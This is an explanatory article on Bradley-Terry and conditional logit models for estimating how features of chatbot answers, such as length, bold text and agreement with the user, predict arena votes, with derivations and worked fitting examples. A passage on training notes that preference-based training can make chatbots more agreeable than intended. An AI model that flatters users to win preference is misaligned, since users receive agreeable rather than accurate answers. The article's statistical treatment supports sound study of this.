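# Bradley-Terry models that estimate how features of AI answers predict human preferences

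## What the model does with a choice between two answers

A Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of comparisons between two things, such as which of two players won or which of two AI answers a user picked. Its oldest use, dating to the 1920s, is to turn a record of wins and losses into a ranking. AI researchers also use a version that estimates how strongly each measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or its agreement with the user, is associated with being chosen.

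To produce the data, a person writes a prompt, two chatbots each write a response, and the person picks one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that collects such choices. Users type whatever they like, see two responses side by side, and learn which chatbots wrote them only after voting. Each vote is one comparison. Sites of this kind call themselves arenas, and they also call comparisons battles.

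Suppose a user asks whether they should pay off their mortgage early, and clearly wants to. Response A is long and endorses the plan. Response B is short and advises against it. The user picks A. This one choice doesn't show whether the length, the endorsement or something else decided it. But across many thousands of comparisons, some long responses disagree with the user and some short ones agree, so the model can estimate how strongly each property predicts the choices.

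### From features to a probability

A feature is any property of a response that can be written as a number. It may be a count (such as the number of headers, bold phrases, or tokens, which are words or pieces of words), a yes or no coded as 1 or 0 (such as whether the response contains a table), or a judge's score. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used all three kinds to analyze votes from Chatbot Arena. Their features included a score from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, which a language model assigned to every response.

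The model gives each response a latent quality, a score that nobody observes and that the model infers from the choices. Economists call it utility. It is a weighted sum of the features:

q = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + …

Here f1, f2 and so on are the feature values, and w1, w2 and so on are their coefficients, which a computer sets to the values that make the observed choices most probable. "Quality" is a slightly misleading word, since it covers anything that gets a response chosen, so a response that is wrong but flattering can have high quality in this sense.

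The probability that the person prefers A depends only on the gap between the two latent qualities:

P(A preferred) = σ(qA − qB)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability above 0% and below 100%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

One justification for the logistic curve assumes that readers judge with some noise. The reader's impression of each response is its latent quality plus a random error, and the reader picks the response that leaves the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, then the reader picks A with probability exactly σ(qA − qB). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out this interpretation along with several others. Under this interpretation,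 the coefficients are measured relative to the amount of noise. If two groups of people had identical tastes but the second group voted more carelessly, every coefficient for the second group would be closer to zero. A small coefficient can therefore reflect either a weak taste or careless voting.

Because the model gives each response a single number, it also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model must predict that A usually beats C. Real preferences may not follow this pattern, and Fang and colleagues list this restriction among the model's main limitations.

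### Only the differences matter

Since the same weights apply to both responses, the subtraction can go feature by feature:

qA − qB = w1·(f1 of A − f1 of B) + w2·(f2 of A − f2 of B) + …

The terms in brackets are the feature differences, and the model uses no other information about the two responses. For a yes-or-no feature, the difference is +1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. A comparison in which both responses agree with the user therefore provides no direct information about how agreement affects preference.

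Some researchers label the difference between two answers directly instead of calculating it by subtraction. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model label each pair, for instance as "A is more truthful", and coded the labels −1, 0 or +1. They then fitted the equation above.

Length is harder to compare, because a gap of 20 tokens is trivial between two essays but large between two one-line replies. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in tokens by the sum of the two lengths, so responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, and responses of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. Fradkin and colleagues take the logarithm of the length, which also makes the difference depend on the ratio of the lengths rather than the raw gap. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026)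 keep the raw difference in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of a French government arena.

Most studies then rescale so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically fall from their average. Fradkin and colleagues use the standard deviation of length across single responses, while Zilinskas and colleagues use the standard deviation of the difference in length between paired responses. "One standard deviation longer" therefore means different things in the two papers, and their length coefficients are not directly comparable.

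### A worked example

Take a model with two features. Length has a coefficient of 0.25 per standard deviation, and agreeing with the user has a coefficient of 0.20. (The numbers are invented, but of a realistic size.) In the mortgage case, say that A is one standard deviation longer than B, and that A agrees with the user where B does not. Both feature differences are then +1:

qA − qB = 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.45

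σ(0.45) = 0.61

The model predicts that people will choose A 61% of the time.

Swapping the labels does not change the model's prediction for either response. If the short, disagreeing response becomes A, both differences become −1, the gap becomes −0.45, and A's probability of winning is σ(−0.45), or 0.39. The long, agreeing response, now labeled B, still wins 61% of the time.

If instead the longer response is the one that disagrees, the effect of agreement offsets most of the effect of length (0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05), and the longer response wins only 51% of the time. The ratio of two coefficients shows how much of one feature makes up for the other. In this model, agreement has the same effect as 0.8 standard deviations of length.

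### What drops out

Some prompts draw better responses than others. If an easy prompt adds the same amount c to the latent quality of both responses, the gap between them is (qA + c) − (qB + c) = qA − qB, so c cancels. The same goes for anything else the two responses share, such as the topic, the language, the time of day, or the voter's mood. The comparison is fair with respect to these factors even if nobody measures them.

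Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, get the same benefit from ratings instead of choices. In their data, people scored up to four responses to one prompt from 1 to 100. They subtract the conversation's average from each feature, so they compare each response only with others that the same person rated for the same prompt.

An effect cancels only if it adds equally to the scores of both options. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example in which 303 students in Vienna chose between pairs of European universities for a semester abroad. A student's knowledge of Spanish, like their age, is the same for both universities, so on its own it cancels. But students who knew Spanish leaned towards Barcelona, and an effect that combines knowledge of Spanish with a property of one university remains in the model. Similarly, a prompt that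 asks for a detailed explanation may raise the value of length. The prompt then affects the choice because it changes the weight on length instead of adding a constant to both scores.

The absolute level of quality also cancels, which loses useful information. The model makes the same prediction for two excellent responses as for two dreadful ones if the gap within each pair is the same. Chatbot Arena lets users declare a tie or call both responses bad, and in the sample of 128,317 votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad". The basic equation has no term for either outcome. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties. Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side and treat "both bad" as a third option with its own utility. That option serves as a zero point for judging whether a pair is good or bad as a whole.

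A logistic regression normally includes an intercept, a constant that remains when every feature difference is zero. Here an intercept would mean that the response labelled A beats an identical response more than half the time. That makes sense only if the label stands for something real, such as a place on the screen. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package for fitting these models, describes an extra term that favours one side, using home advantage in baseball as its example.

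For chatbot responses, the advantage from position is usually tiny. Fradkin and colleagues estimated it at 0.02 for the response on the right, with a standard error of 0.01, which raises that response's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 50.5%. In the French arena, response A won 49.94% of the decisive votes. However, human participants in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, mildly favoured responses further to the right, so the term is worth checking before leaving it out.

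### Reading a coefficient

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. At 61%, the odds are 0.61/0.39, or about 1.57 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0.45. This matches the gap in the worked example because the logistic function is the inverse of the conversion from probability to log-odds. A feature coefficient is therefore the change in the log-odds of winning for a one-unit feature difference, with the other terms held fixed. It measures an association, so adding the feature to a response may or may not win it votes.

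The odds ratio for a feature with coefficient w is e^w, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. In the example, it is e^0.25 = 1.28 for length and e^0.20 = 1.22 for agreement. Odds ratios multiply because coefficients add, so the odds ratio for the two features together is e^(0.25 + 0.20) = 1.57.

For two otherwise equal responses, the win probability is the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio. *PRISM-X* reports an odds ratio of 1.33 for specificity, which gives a win probability of 1.33/2.33, or 57%. The table shows both steps for the example and for some published estimates.

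| Feature difference | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response on the right (Fradkin and colleagues) | 0.02 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Bold text, one standard deviation more (Zilinskas and colleagues) | 0.10 | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| Contains a table (Fradkin and colleagues) | 0.16 | 1.17 | 54.0% |
| Agrees with the user (invented) | 0.20 | 1.22 | 55.0% |
| One standard deviation longer (invented) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 56.2% |
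| Baseball team playing at home (*Bradley-Terry Models in R*) | 0.30 | 1.35 | 57.5% |
| One standard deviation longer (Fradkin and colleagues) | 0.39 | 1.48 | 59.6% |

Zilinskas and colleagues give their results as percentage changes in the odds, which are often mistaken for changes in the percentage of votes won. In the row for bold text, the change is +11.0%. Starting from an even match, that means between two and three more wins in every hundred votes, rather than eleven more.

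Dividing a small coefficient by four gives the approximate gain in win probability from an even match, so a coefficient of 0.20 adds about five percentage points. This approximation fails when one response is already far ahead. If response A leads by 2 on the log-odds scale, it wins 88.1% of the time, and a further 0.25 raises that only to 90.5%. Adding 0.25 multiplies the odds by 1.28 wherever A starts, but this adds less probability when A is already very likely to win.

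### Ranking chatbots and explaining choices

The same equation serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is ranking, where the competitors are the chatbots. Each chatbot has one strength, and the probability that it wins is σ of its strength minus its opponent's. Chiang and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every strength doesn't change these probabilities, so they fix one chatbot's strength at zero and measure the others relative to it. Arenas usually publish the strengths on a scale that is easier to read. On the scale Zilinskas and colleagues use, a 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning, so a log-odds difference of 0.25 is about 43 points.

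When a Bradley-Terry model is used to explain choices, the competitors are individual responses, and the aim is to estimate the feature coefficients. Such a model can make predictions about responses from a chatbot that isn't in the data, which a ranking cannot do. It also captures variation among a chatbot's responses, which a ranking averages away. In the Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between chatbots' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in judged accuracy. The rest was variation among responses by the same chatbot.

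One model can estimate both chatbot terms and feature effects. Li and colleagues give every chatbot a column in the data, with +1 if it wrote the left-hand response, −1 if it wrote the right-hand one and 0 otherwise, and then add columns for the feature differences. This treats authorship as another kind of feature, and the coefficient on each chatbot's column is its chatbot term. Suppose the chatbot that wrote response A has a term 0.30 below its rival's. Response A's advantages in length and agreement from the worked example add 0.45, so the gap is −0.30 + 0.45 = 0.15, and the model predicts that response A wins 54% of the time even though it came from the weaker chatbot.

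The feature coefficients matter because developers use choices like these to train chatbots. In the procedure that Sharma and colleagues describe, developers fit a preference model to human comparisons and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly. Fang and colleagues note that such preference models often use the Bradley-Terry equation too, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. If people tend to pick the response that agrees with them, training can make chatbots more agreeable even if no developer intended it. Votes also affect chatbots' reputations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard built on these votes, and that the company behind it is earning money from paid evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year. A chatbot can rank higher on that leaderboard partly because its responses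 are long and neatly formatted, and a ranking that gives each chatbot a single strength cannot show how much those features contribute.

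## From ranking players to weighting features, 1927 to 2019

For more than forty years, the Bradley-Terry model did not include features. The version that weights them dates from the 1970s and builds on an older idea about why people's choices are inconsistent.

### Thurstone's noisy impressions

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He observed that a person who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always pick the same one, and inferred that a specimen leaves a slightly different impression each time. He spaced his scale so that the impressions from any one specimen follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and acknowledged that such a scale is an artificial construct.

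The law converts a proportion of judgments into a distance:

S1 − S2 = z · √(s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)

S1 and S2 are the positions of two specimens on the scale, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the impressions they make. The value of z comes from a table of the normal distribution, and is 0.71 if people prefer specimen 1 in 76% of judgments. The correlation r measures how the two impressions vary together. It can be positive because a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, or negative because a very fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse.

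If r can differ for every pair, the law has more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the standard deviations are equal and r is zero. With the common standard deviation as the unit, the distance between two specimens is 1.41·z, so a 76% preference corresponds to a distance of 1.0. Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse work, but the usual noise-based justification of the Bradley-Terry model makes the same two assumptions.

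Thurstone first considered one observer who judges each pair many times. Pooling many people who judge each pair once requires another assumption, which he thought safe unless prejudices for or against particular elements of an item split the group. Arena votes come from such a pool, and some voters probably like bullet points much more than others.

### Playing strengths

Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players. He gave each player a positive number, which he called a playing strength, and made the chance of winning proportional to it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In their form, an item with strength γi beats an item with strength γj with probability

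P(i beats j) = γi / (γi + γj)

A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 in 6/8, or 75%, of their games, so the odds are 3 to 1. The player of strength 2 has odds of 2 to 1 against a player of strength 1. The strongest player's odds against the weakest are the product of these, 6 to 1. In 1955 I. J. Good showed that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the model.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about choice in general, the choice axiom. Suppose a person chooses from a large set T and picks each item i with probability pT(i). If the menu shrinks to a smaller set S, the remaining items keep their relative probabilities:

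pS(i) = pT(i) / (the sum of pT(k) over every item k in S)

Suppose a diner orders soup 30% of the time and salad 10% of the time. When the kitchen has only soup and salad, the diner will order soup 30/40 of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with strengths of 30 and 10.

The axiom fails when some options are near-duplicates. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the town then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under the axiom, driving and the red bus stay equally likely, so the commuter now drives only a third of the time. But the color of the new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less. This problem cannot arise when a reader sees only two responses, but it can when a study asks people to pick the best of four and two of the four are nearly the same.

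### Deriving the logistic curve

Replacing Thurstone's normal noise with Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve of the previous section, and the proof takes only a few steps. Write ui for the latent quality of item i, and let a reader's impression of it be ui plus a random error. Under the Gumbel distribution, the error falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), where exp(y) is another way of writing e^y. The impression of item j therefore falls below x with probability

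exp(−e^(−(x − uj))) = exp(−γj·e^(−x)), where γj = e^(uj)

Differentiating the same expression for item i gives the probability density of its impression at x:

γi·e^(−x)·exp(−γi·e^(−x))

Item i wins if its impression lands at some value x and the impression of item j lands below x. Because the errors are independent, the two expressions multiply. Adding up over every possible x gives

P(i beats j) = ∫ γi·e^(−x)·exp(−(γi + γj)·e^(−x)) dx, for x from −∞ to ∞

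Substituting t = e^(−x) makes the integral easy:

P(i beats j) = γi · ∫ exp(−(γi + γj)·t) dt = γi / (γi + γj), for t from 0 to ∞

This is Bradley and Terry's ratio. Dividing the top and bottom by γi turns it into the logistic form:

1 / (1 + γj/γi) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ui − uj))) = σ(ui − uj)

In 1967 Thompson and Singh gave a psychological reason for using the Gumbel distribution. Suppose an impression comes from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression is approximately normal. If it responds only to the strongest, the impression is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. It is hard to say which is closer to how people read chatbot responses, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't depend on the answer. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the model, and several don't involve noisy impressions.

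If the noise is normal, the difference between the two errors is normal too, and the win probability follows the cumulative normal curve, or probit. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model. If the two curves are scaled so that both give 73.1% at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 0.45 the logistic curve gives 61.1% and the normal curve 60.9%. They differ noticeably only when one item is far ahead. At a gap of 4, the weaker item wins 1.8% of the time under the logistic curve and 0.7% under the normal one.

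Single features of responses rarely create gaps that large, so the choice of curve should make little difference to conclusions about them. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study by Stern that suggests the same for applications generally. The choice of curve does change the coefficients. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, a probit coefficient is about 0.6 times the logistic one, and raising e to the power of the probit coefficient does not give an odds ratio.

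### An arbitrary zero

As with chatbot rankings, the data determine only differences in strength, because adding a constant c to every u multiplies every γ by e^c, which cancels from the ratio. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* illustrates this with four statistics journals, where a journal wins each time a paper in one of the others cites it. With *Biometrika* set at 0, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (JASA) has a strength of −0.48 and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B* has 0.27. With JASA set at 0 instead, *Biometrika* has 0.48 and *Series B* has 0.75. Every strength rises by 0.48, so the gaps and the predictions stay the same.

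The difference in strength between two items can be estimated only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose one group of chatbots answered only French prompts and another only English ones, so the two groups were never compared. An analyst could then raise every strength in one group by the same amount without changing any predicted result. The votes could be used to rank the chatbots within each group, but not to tell which group was better.

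### Replacing the player with its features

*Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Springall, 1973) adapted the model to experiments that vary a product's ingredients. A response surface is a formula that relates a result to quantities the experimenter controls, such as the amounts of sugar and salt in a recipe. Classical methods for fitting one rely on assumptions that are often hard to justify when the result is a subjective judgment. Springall instead fitted the surface to paired comparisons, using food testing as an example.

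This approach computes a recipe's strength as a weighted sum of its features, like the latent quality in the previous section, instead of estimating a separate strength for each recipe. Statisticians write this sum as xi·v, where xi stands for the features of item i and v for their coefficients. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* explains, such models are linear in the coefficients. They can still be nonlinear in the ingredients. For example, an analyst can add the square of the sugar content as another feature, so that the predicted appeal rises to a peak and then falls. An analyst can treat the length of a response the same way.

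The weighted sum needs far fewer parameters than one strength per item, but it gives two items with the same features the same strength. In the journal data, a model with country of origin as its only feature gives British journals an advantage of 1.27 over American ones, or a 78% chance of winning. It also predicts an even split between the two American journals, JASA and *Communications in Statistics*, but JASA won 813 of their 881 contests. The model's deviance, a measure of misfit, is 1,139, compared with 4.3 when every journal has its own strength and 1,925 when all four are equal.

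Economists developed the same equation to study decisions such as where to live. McFadden (1972) called the method conditional logit in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that preceded the 1973 publication that researchers usually cite. The probability of choosing option i from a set S is

P(i) = exp(xi·v) / (the sum of exp(xk·v) over every option k in S)

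With two options, the formula reduces to σ((xi − xj)·v), which is a Bradley-Terry model with features and no free strengths.

Lecture notes by Rodríguez contrast conditional logit with the usual multinomial logit, which predicts a choice from characteristics of the person choosing, such as age, and estimates a separate set of coefficients for every option. That would not work for chatbot responses, because almost every response is new and appears in only one comparison. Conditional logit estimates a single set of coefficients for the responses' features, so every comparison helps estimate the same few coefficients.

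*Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, also by McFadden, assumes that a consumer weighs the attributes of each home and chooses the home with the highest utility. The coefficients then describe the consumer's tastes. The paper also relaxes the independence assumption behind the red-bus problem, so that similar options can compete more closely with each other. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) acknowledged that researchers can fit the equation without accepting the theory, though he added that this might be a misuse. A good fit to arena votes is therefore not evidence that voters consciously weigh the features in the equation.

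### Strengths and features together

An analyst can also keep the free strengths and add the features:

P(i beats j) = σ(ui − uj + (xi − xj)·v)

*Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) studies a general version of this model. The features in x may change from one comparison to the next, while the coefficients in v stay the same. For example, x can represent home advantage by equaling 1 for the home team and 0 for its opponent. Fang and colleagues call such features dynamic, and call a feature static if an item has the same value in every comparison. In an arena, ui can represent the chatbot and xi the features of a particular response, so length and formatting are dynamic.

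*BTLLasso* (Schauberger and Tutz, 2017), a technical report that became a journal article in 2019, provides the most complete framework for these models. One example covers the 306 football matches of a German Bundesliga season. A team's running distance and share of possession vary by match, while the market value of its players is a single figure for the whole season. Another example uses a survey in which 2,003 people rated German political parties. Age is a characteristic of the voter, so the model gives it a separate coefficient for each party. The distance between a voter's position on climate policy and a party's depends on both the voter and the party, and a single coefficient can cover all the parties.

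The coefficient of a static feature can't be estimated when every item also has its own freely estimated strength. Suppose that one chatbot's responses are always exactly one standard deviation longer than another's, and that it leads by 0.55 on the log-odds scale. The lead could reflect a strength difference of 0.30 and a length coefficient of 0.25, a difference of 0.55 and a coefficient of zero, or a difference of zero and a coefficient of 0.55. More votes wouldn't show which is right, because the length coefficient can be estimated only if the difference in length varies between comparisons of the same chatbots.

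Schauberger and Tutz handle static features by penalizing differences between the free strengths. As much as possible is then attributed to the features, and the rest to the free strengths. As the penalty grows, the free strengths become equal, which leaves Springall's model. Schauberger and Tutz consider that model "hardly appropriate" when only a few features are available. Their penalty produces a unique answer by favoring explanations that use features, so the answer doesn't show that the features are what matter.

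These forms of the model differ in what they can predict about a response that nobody has voted on:

| Form | Equation | New response from a known chatbot | Response from an unknown chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free strengths only | σ(ui − uj) | Same prediction as for its other responses | No prediction |
| Features only (every u is zero) | σ((xi − xj)·v) | Prediction from the features | Prediction from the features |
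| Both | σ(ui − uj + (xi − xj)·v) | Prediction from the features and the chatbot's strength | Prediction only if the analyst assumes a strength |

The pure feature model applies most widely, but it has no term for a chatbot's merits that its features don't measure. If the best chatbots also write long responses, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of whatever else they do well.

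*Bradley-Terry Models in R* suggests a compromise in which an item's strength is the weighted sum of its features plus a random deviation that averages zero. The analyst can then estimate a new item's strength from its features and use the typical size of the deviations to judge how far off the estimate might be.

### Ties

Neither Thurstone's method nor the Bradley-Terry formula allows for ties. Statisticians proposed two ways to include them before Springall added features. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

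Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot tell two items apart when the perceived difference is below a threshold η. With θ = e^η,

P(i wins) = γi / (γi + θ·γj) = σ(ui − uj − η)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)·γi·γj / ((γi + θ·γj)·(θ·γi + γj))

Extra thresholds extend this approach to graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

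P(i wins) = γi / (γi + γj + ν·√(γi·γj))

P(tie) = ν·√(γi·γj) / (γi + γj + ν·√(γi·γj))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. In both models, a tie is most likely between equally strong items, where its probability is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in Rao and Kupper's model and ν/(2 + ν) in Davidson's.

Davidson's formula keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities at γi/γj, as Luce's axiom requires. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Rao and Kupper's formula does not. The difference matters for studies that drop ties, as Zilinskas and colleagues did. If Davidson's model is right, the remaining votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*.

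The treatment of ties can change the estimated gap between two items. For example, if two items have strengths of 4 and 1, the true gap is 1.39 on the log-odds scale. If evenly matched items tie 20% of the time, then ν = 0.5 and θ = 1.5. Under these assumptions, the last two rows of the table show the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would recover from a very large number of votes.

| | If Davidson's model is true | If Rao and Kupper's model is true |
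|---|---|---|
| Stronger item wins | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| Tie | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Weaker item wins | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Estimated gap, dropping ties | 1.39 | 1.63 |
| Estimated gap, counting a tie as half a win for each | 1.10 | 1.34 |

Neither dropping ties nor counting them as half-wins is right under both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's. This also holds for the small gaps that single features produce. At this tie rate, dropping ties inflates coefficients by about 20% if Rao and Kupper are right, and counting ties as half-wins shrinks them by about 20% if Davidson is right. Two teams that handle ties differently could therefore report noticeably different coefficients for answer length from the same votes. Ratios between coefficients are more reliable, because each method scales all the coefficients by about the same factor.

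Counting a tie as half a win is also safer for ranking items than for measuring effects. Firth and colleagues note that, in a tournament where every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

Both models have a single tie parameter, and Ameli and colleagues found that each reproduced the ties in Chatbot Arena votes with errors of more than 10%. When they let the parameter vary by pair, building it from a contribution by each chatbot, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. How often two chatbots tie evidently depends on more than how close they are in strength.

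## Fitting the coefficients by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. A computer repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to increase the log-likelihood, which has at most one maximum. The curvature of the log-likelihood near that maximum gives the standard errors. For some data, the log-likelihood has no maximum, so the maximum likelihood estimates don't exist.

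### The log-likelihood

For each comparison, let y be 1 if the person chose response A and 0 if they chose B. Let d be the list of feature differences, with dj the difference on feature j. The gap in latent quality is w·d, the sum of each coefficient times its feature difference. Under the model, A wins with probability p = σ(w·d), so the person's actual choice has probability p if y = 1 and 1 − p if y = 0.

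If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole set of choices is the product of these terms. This product, as a function of the coefficients, is the likelihood. It is inconveniently small (100 coin flips already give about 10^−30), so statisticians work with its logarithm, which has its peak in the same place. With Σ meaning a sum over all comparisons,

ℓ(w) = Σ [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

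The log-odds ln p − ln(1 − p) equal w·d, and ln(1 − p) equals −ln(1 + e^(w·d)). Substituting both gives a form that is easier to differentiate:

ℓ(w) = Σ [y·(w·d) − ln(1 + e^(w·d))]

The derivative of ln(1 + e^z) is e^z/(1 + e^z), which is σ(z). The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to coefficient j is therefore

gj = Σ dj·(y − p)

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a coefficient is the sum, over all comparisons, of the feature difference multiplied by the observed outcome minus the predicted one. The list of these slopes is the gradient. At the maximum, every slope is zero. For a yes-or-no feature, this means that in comparisons where only one response has the feature, the number of wins the model predicts for responses with the feature equals the number they actually won.

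Differentiating again gives the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the curve bends:

Hjk = −Σ p·(1 − p)·dj·dk

The log-likelihood is concave. Its second derivative in any direction v of the coefficients is −Σ p·(1 − p)·(v·d)², which can't be positive because each term in the sum is a positive number times a square. The log-likelihood therefore can't have a second, lower peak. If no direction v makes v·d zero in every comparison, it curves downward in every direction and has at most one maximum.

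*Bradley-Terry Models in R* notes that standard software for generalized linear models can fit the coefficients, so an analyst rarely needs to write code for this. In a general logistic regression program, the analyst enters the feature differences as the predictors and removes the intercept.

### Newton's method with one feature

Newton's method replaces the curve near the current coefficients with a parabola of the same slope and curvature, and jumps to the top of the parabola. With J for the Hessian with its sign reversed, called the information matrix, each step is

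new w = w + J⁻¹·g

Suppose in each of 100 comparisons, exactly one of the two responses contains a table, and the one with the table wins 60 times. If we label that response A, then d = 1 in every comparison, the gradient is 60 − 100p, and the information is 100·p·(1 − p).

| Coefficient | Predicted wins | Gradient | Information | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 10/25 = 0.400 |
| 0.400 | 59.87 | 0.13 | 24.03 | 0.13/24.03 = 0.0055 |
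| 0.4055 | 60.00 | 0.00 | 24.00 | 0 |

Two steps are enough, but this case can also be solved exactly without iteration, because the model matches the observed odds of 60 to 40 when the coefficient is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4055.

The standard error is the square root of the inverse of the information, 1/√24 = 0.204. If the peak is sharply curved, the data become much less probable as the coefficient moves away from its estimate, so the information is large and the standard error small. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.005 to 0.806. These limits correspond to win probabilities of 50.1% and 69.1%, so a table could have almost no effect or a large one. 100 comparisons are therefore far too few to measure effects of the size that arena studies report.

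For a weak feature, p is close to one half, so each comparison in which the feature differs by one unit adds about 1/4 to the information. The standard error is then about 2/√n, where n is the number of these comparisons. For a coefficient of 0.02 to be two standard errors from zero, n must be about 40,000.

Newton's method can overshoot. In the same data, the log-likelihood curve is so nearly straight at a coefficient of 3 that the parabola fitted there has its top at −4.8. A step from 3 to −4.8 lowers the log-likelihood from −125 to −289, further from its peak of −67. Starting from zero avoids the problem here, and good software shortens any step that makes the fit worse.

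### Two features that occur together

Now suppose that responses differ in two yes-or-no features, being long (L) and using bold text (B), which often occur together. The two responses differ only in L in 100 comparisons and only in B in another 100. In the remaining 130, one response has both features and the other has neither. The table shows how often the response with the feature or features wins, along with the predictions of two fitted models.

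| What the winning side has | Comparisons | Wins | Observed rate | L and B fitted together | L fitted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L only | 100 | 60 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| B only | 100 | 60 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| L and B | 130 | 90 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 65.2% |

When fitted together, both coefficients are 0.4055, which is an odds ratio of 1.5 for each feature. Responses with both features then have odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which matches the observed 90 to 40. Starting from zero, Newton's method moves both coefficients to 0.389, then 0.4054, then 0.4055.

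If the analyst leaves bold text out of the model, the odds ratio for length rises to 1.875. Long responses won 60 + 90 = 150 of the 230 comparisons in which length differed and lost 80, and 150/80 = 1.875. Comparisons in which only bold text differed don't affect this estimate, because their difference in length is zero. The length coefficient rises by more than 50%, to 0.629, because it now includes some of the advantage of bold text, which tends to appear in long responses.

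The standard errors change in the other direction. The error for length is 0.138 when it is fitted alone and 0.165 when it is fitted with bold text, even though the richer model describes the data better. The information matrix shows why. The comparisons that differ only in length add 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 to the entry for length. The 130 mixed comparisons add 130 × 0.692 × 0.308 = 27.7, but they add the same amount to the entry for bold and to the entry that links the two:

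J = [51.7, 27.7; 27.7, 51.7]

Inverting the matrix gives each coefficient a variance of 0.0271 and a standard error of 0.165. The mixed comparisons are good evidence about the sum of the two coefficients but don't show how much of it belongs to each. If the coefficient for bold were known, the data would provide 51.7 units of information about the coefficient for length. Because both coefficients must be estimated, the data provide only 36.9 units.

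The two estimates also have a correlation of −0.54, so if the length coefficient is too high by chance, the bold coefficient is probably too low. Their sum, 0.811, has a standard error of 0.159, while their difference has a standard error of 0.289. The data therefore give strong evidence about the effect of length and bold together, but only weak evidence about which matters more.

The problem gets worse as the overlap grows. With 10 length-only and 10 bold-only comparisons instead of 100 of each, and the same win rates, the estimates stay at 0.405 but their standard errors rise to 0.466. Their sum still has a standard error of 0.186. An analyst who looked only at the separate estimates might conclude that neither feature mattered, even though the data clearly show that at least one does.

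### When there is no finite or unique estimate

If the response with a table won all 100 comparisons, the gradient would be 100·(1 − p), which is positive at every finite coefficient. A larger coefficient would always make the data more probable, so the likelihood would have no maximum. Newton's method would move the coefficient to 2, then 3.1, then 4.2, and keep adding about 1 until the software stopped.

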